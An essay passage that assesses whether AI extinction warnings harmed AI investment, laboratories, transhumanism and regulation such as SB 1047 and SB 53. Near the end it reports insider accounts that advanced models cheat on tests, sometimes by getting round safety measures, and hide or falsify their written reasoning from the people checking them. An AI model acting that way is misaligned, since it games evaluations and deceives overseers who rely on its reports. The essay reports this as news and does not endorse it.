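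Attacks on AI developers also harm the people who warn of extinction, almost all of whom condemn the violence. The White House's adviser blamed them as a group for one man's alleged crime, and officials have begun to treat hostility to technology as a security problem. MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label* summarises reporting by *WIRED* on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from American law enforcement, some of which use the term "anti-tech extremism". In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that at least one AI company was planning to watch its critics too. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to watch for more, but Lubrano warns that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence.

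The firebombing did not discredit the warnings for long. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes alarm among politicians of both parties by the following afternoon, after the Hugging Face incident had already unsettled Washington. Altman, who had asked for calmer language in April, was by then calling for a slowdown himself.

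## What happened to AI research, transhumanism and regulation as the warnings spread

If extinction warnings do the harm their critics predict, AI developers should have found it harder to raise money, hire researchers and avoid restrictive laws as the warnings spread. Goertzel's essay on the Scary Idea appeared sixteen years ago, so enough time has passed to test that prediction.

### Money and talent

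Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, put corporate investment in AI worldwide at $252 billion in 2024, almost thirteen times as much as ten years earlier. The same ten years included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of AI scientists signed in 2023.

Investment in AI fell by about a fifth in 2023, the year of the best-known open letters about AI's dangers. But interest rates had risen sharply, which hurt technology companies of every kind. Meanwhile, private investment in generative AI, which produces things like text and images, rose to nearly eight times its 2022 level. The letters were largely a reaction to generative AI, so if they had frightened investors, investment in it should have fallen first.

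Sales grew even faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) was roughly $2 billion at the end of 2023, according to press reports. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which uses figures from the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year. In September, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was about $65 billion.

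People also kept joining the field. About 13,000 attended NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, in 2019, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2015. The warnings did draw some eminent people away from AI research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio turned from making AI more capable to making it safe. This is the loss of recruits that Goertzel pointed out in 2010, but newcomers have far outnumbered the people who left.

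Researchers who remembered the AI winter worried most about losing public grants. In May 2023, between two well-known open letters warning about AI, the US government announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Partly because of the danger, Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI that later became its AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, it planned to spare AI research.

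### Laboratories that grew out of the fear

Some of this growth happened because people were afraid of AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the following year that AI was his "number one risk for this century". He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at SIAI's Singularity Summit in 2010, and through it they met Peter Thiel, an investor and one of SIAI's main donors. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky and wanted some influence over how DeepMind handled safety.

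In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, he told Musk in an email, which later came out in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In December, the two helped to launch OpenAI, whose backers pledged $1 billion.

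Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking laboratories to pause in 2023.

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, and the claim is surely exaggerated, since neural networks were improving quickly for technical reasons and Google was already spending heavily on them. But he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

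Each new laboratory promised to be more careful than the existing ones, but each also added to the competition. Goertzel and the AI researchers had feared nearly the opposite harm, a loss of funding. For Yudkowsky, who now wants everyone to stop, the added competition is much worse.

### Do the warnings advertise AI?

Critics who call extinction talk a sales pitch claim both that it brings companies money and that companies engage in it for that reason.

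OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is probably the best example of the first claim. In February 2019, the company held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and OpenAI, then fairly obscure, became much better known. Nine months later, it released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared danger was propaganda, though, rather than human extinction.

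A frightening story may help a company raise capital, because investors are betting on how powerful its future products will be, although the fall in share prices in September 2026 is slight evidence against this. The story seems less likely to attract customers, and the $100 billion is revenue from customers. A firm that pays for a coding assistant wants working code, and a warning that the supplier's next model might exterminate humanity gives it no obvious reason to renew its subscription.

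Musk's conduct is the strongest evidence for the second claim. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. When he announced it that July, he said he would have liked to pause the technology but did not think this was realistic, so he would take part.

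That could be an excuse, but Altman had made the same argument to Musk eight years before. People who think that AI is dangerous, that nobody can stop it and that they would build it more responsibly than their rivals will take any new warning as a further reason to build it. They can be sincere and still do everything that a cynical salesman would. Their sincerity therefore matters less than the critics suppose, because they would halt only if they believed that others would halt too.

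### Growth does not prove that the warnings did no harm

An industry can grow enormously while something holds it back. If nobody had ever mentioned extinction, the two companies might have had $130 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, in which case the warnings cost them $30 billion, or neither company might exist. Researchers can't tell which is right because they can't observe the same sixteen years without the warnings.

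The available substitutes are all poor. Forecasts give a rough baseline, and revenue beat the ones Todd collected. But the forecasters made their predictions in 2025 and already knew about the open letters, so they had allowed for whatever harm they expected the letters to do. Beating the forecasts suggests only that the warnings did no more damage than expected, and July 2026 came before the loudest warnings. Countries also differ in too many other ways to compare, including their access to advanced chips.

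The comparison between generative AI and the rest of the field in 2023 is a little better, because both faced the same interest rates. But ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, made investors very eager to fund generative AI in particular. Its success could easily have hidden a smaller loss of investment caused by fear.

The warnings could also do harm later. Investors who were unmoved in 2023 might withdraw after a serious accident if years of warnings had led them to see it as the start of something worse. The nuclear industry, too, grew for a long time before its accidents.

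Still, the figures rule out the researchers' worst fear, that warnings would help bring on another AI winter. Anyone who thinks the warnings did smaller, hidden damage now needs to point to an example, such as a cancelled grant or a closed project. ITIF named neither in 2016, and investment since then has made its case harder to argue.

### From the open letters to SB 1047

No leading laboratory paused after the March 2023 letter. Governments responded more than companies did. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

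Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote the 2024 article on "technopanic", argued at the end of that year that the warnings had backfired. She wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that people who warned of extinction gained influence in 2023 and then asked for too much. One group wanted a strict licensing system, another wanted a 20-year pause, and a report for the US government raised the possibility of jail for people who released dangerous models.

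Her best evidence is the Center for AI Safety's proposal to ban the open release of any model that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was over that limit, but it did no catastrophic damage and was obsolete by 2026. Campaigners who set a new limit just above the current models every year give people a reason to stop believing them.

Weiss-Blatt's two "cautionary tales" about law are less convincing. The first is the European Union's AI Act. Gabriele Mazzini, its lead author, later said it may have set the bar too high, and Techdirt presents his regret as a result of the panic. But the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and most of it deals with matters such as discrimination, surveillance and product safety. Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark with persuading the EU to cover general-purpose AI. If she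 is right, extinction warnings may be partly to blame for that part, but hardly for the whole act.

The second is SB 1047, the California bill that Soares thought too timid. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Weiss-Blatt describes how academics and start-ups, caught off guard by the liability rules, formed a coalition against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his main objections was that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. This objection suggests that he did not think the danger was entirely imaginary.

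Newsom's next decision doesn't fit Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that politicians who listen to such fears come to regret it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that December. The backlash therefore gave the industry a year's delay and a weaker law. It hurt the people who had given the warnings most, while AI research lost nothing from the earlier bill because it never took effect.

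### What voters were angry about in 2026

Democrats, who had talked about AI a good deal, won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue. Its list of what candidates of both parties campaigned on covers lost jobs, rising electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not extinction. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* similarly describes the popular debate of 2025 as being about people losing their work and dignity to machines.

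In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight found advertisements against the technology industry in 136 races for Congress and state governorships. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, though a few warned of AI's dangers. The group searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but for nothing about superintelligence or extinction, so it would have missed an advertisement that talked only about extinction. Tech Oversight also wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it had a reason to present the message as a success.

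Data centres did worst of all, losing 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them that Gage (2026) counts in *The AI Factions*. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, says the measures halted, delayed or banned data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Bans on that scale would restrict AI development far more than any law passed because of extinction warnings has.

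It is harder to say whether AI changed the result. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since someone who was always going to vote Democratic can still call AI a major factor. Because the poll grouped AI with data centres, it can't show how many voters were thinking of extinction rather than their electricity bills.

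Fear of AI did raise political money. By Gage's count, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on AI. Groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the technology companies spent $44.4 million of it, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence that voters punished them for the industry's support. But Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money, which could matter more to the industry than the lost seats.

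### Rules written with catastrophe in mind

Congress had done very little before the elections. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed national rules that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Its main requirements for large developers include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

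The executives' warnings in September led to more discussion than legislation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing for a vote on their AI bill. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a weak one about electricity costs.

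*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal bills that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike Obernolte and Trahan's plan from six months earlier. The table separates these bills from measures that have other causes.

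| Measure | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Electricity bills and other local effects | Passed in more than 30 places |
| EU AI Act | Mostly rights and product safety, with some rules on the largest models | Law |
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous advanced models | Before Congress |
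| MONITOR Act | Dangerous advanced models, with a licence needed before release | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous advanced models | Discussion draft |

Even the measures about catastrophe cover harms far short of extinction. SB 53 counts an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. A legislator could vote for that with only cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind. Events such as the Hugging Face incident had also given Congress reasons to act that did not depend on predictions. The warnings probably helped to put such bills on the agenda, but nobody can say how much.

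The bills also would not burden AI research as a whole. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it concentrates on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, so it would have little effect on a university laboratory. Max More would find the MONITOR Act harder to accept, since a licensing agency is what he had in mind when he criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But Hashim and colleagues think the act would largely put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The White House has already told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

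Hashim predicts that a strong bill will pass in the first few months of 2027. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If it becomes law, critics will have a first federal law on which to test their prediction that such laws chill useful research.

### Fear inside the laboratories

The clearest sign that fear might slow AI comes from the people building it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for the news site Axios on the debate inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. They said many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders believe the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

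One of their reasons is that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Another is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it doing something wrong, but according to Mills, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

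The employees who talked to Axios may not be typical, because the two companies have thousands of employees and most of them did not talk to it. That is a more reasonable concern than whether the warnings are advertising. A sceptic could suspect advertising because these models are also said to be far more powerful than anything on sale, and because Anthropic had recently become a public company. But the employees' main complaint is that their executives may choose profit over safety, which would be unusual in advertising.

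OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

If the companies do slow down, some of AI's benefits will arrive later, as Goertzel and More feared. But the employees Mills describes were reacting mainly to what their own models did in tests, so it would be wrong to blame that delay on extinction warnings.

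Some people in this debate would keep the strongest models inside AI companies. That could protect the public from misuse, but it would also hide from outsiders what the models can do. People who want warnings kept quiet to protect the field's reputation might like that secrecy, even though nobody would have adopted the restriction for that reason. Anthropic's reply suggests a weakness in the idea, because a model that can escape or deceive is dangerous to the public wherever it runs.

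### The fortunes of transhumanism

Transhumanist organisations have fared worse than AI companies, mostly for reasons that have little to do with extinction warnings. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, declaring its mission "essentially completed". Humanity+ survived and was still bringing the old Extropians together for debates in January 2026, but it has always been small, which makes its ups and downs hard to trace to any one cause.

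The Singularity Summit is a better candidate for something transhumanism lost because of worry about AI. At the end of 2012, SIAI sold the conference to Singularity University, a company offering courses on new technology, to concentrate on AI safety research. The yearly meetings then ended. Transhumanists lost their best-known forum because the organisers had decided that one danger mattered more than the rest of the programme, not because anyone had frightened the audience away.

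The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the university's philosophy faculty, which stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze began well before the open letters of 2023 and Bostrom's apology for his old email. The letters or the email might have influenced the final decision, but the university has not said so, and it praised the institute's contribution to its field.

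The institute had not run out of donors either, since the ban on fundraising would not have mattered if it had. Much of its funding had come from donors worried about catastrophe, including more than £13 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018. The warnings kept Bostrom and Sandberg, two of the most prominent academic transhumanists, employed for years.

Research on ageing, the cause most transhumanists care about most, attracted more money in the same period. Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and Altos Labs, which aims to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Such companies usually describe their work as medicine and avoid the word "transhumanism". This may be why the movement's poor image has harmed them so little, and it would also protect them if extinction warnings made that image worse.

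Some of the money came from people who had given the warnings. Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan. Musk, who argued that people would need to join their minds to computers to keep up with AI, co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. It put its first implant into a patient in January 2024.
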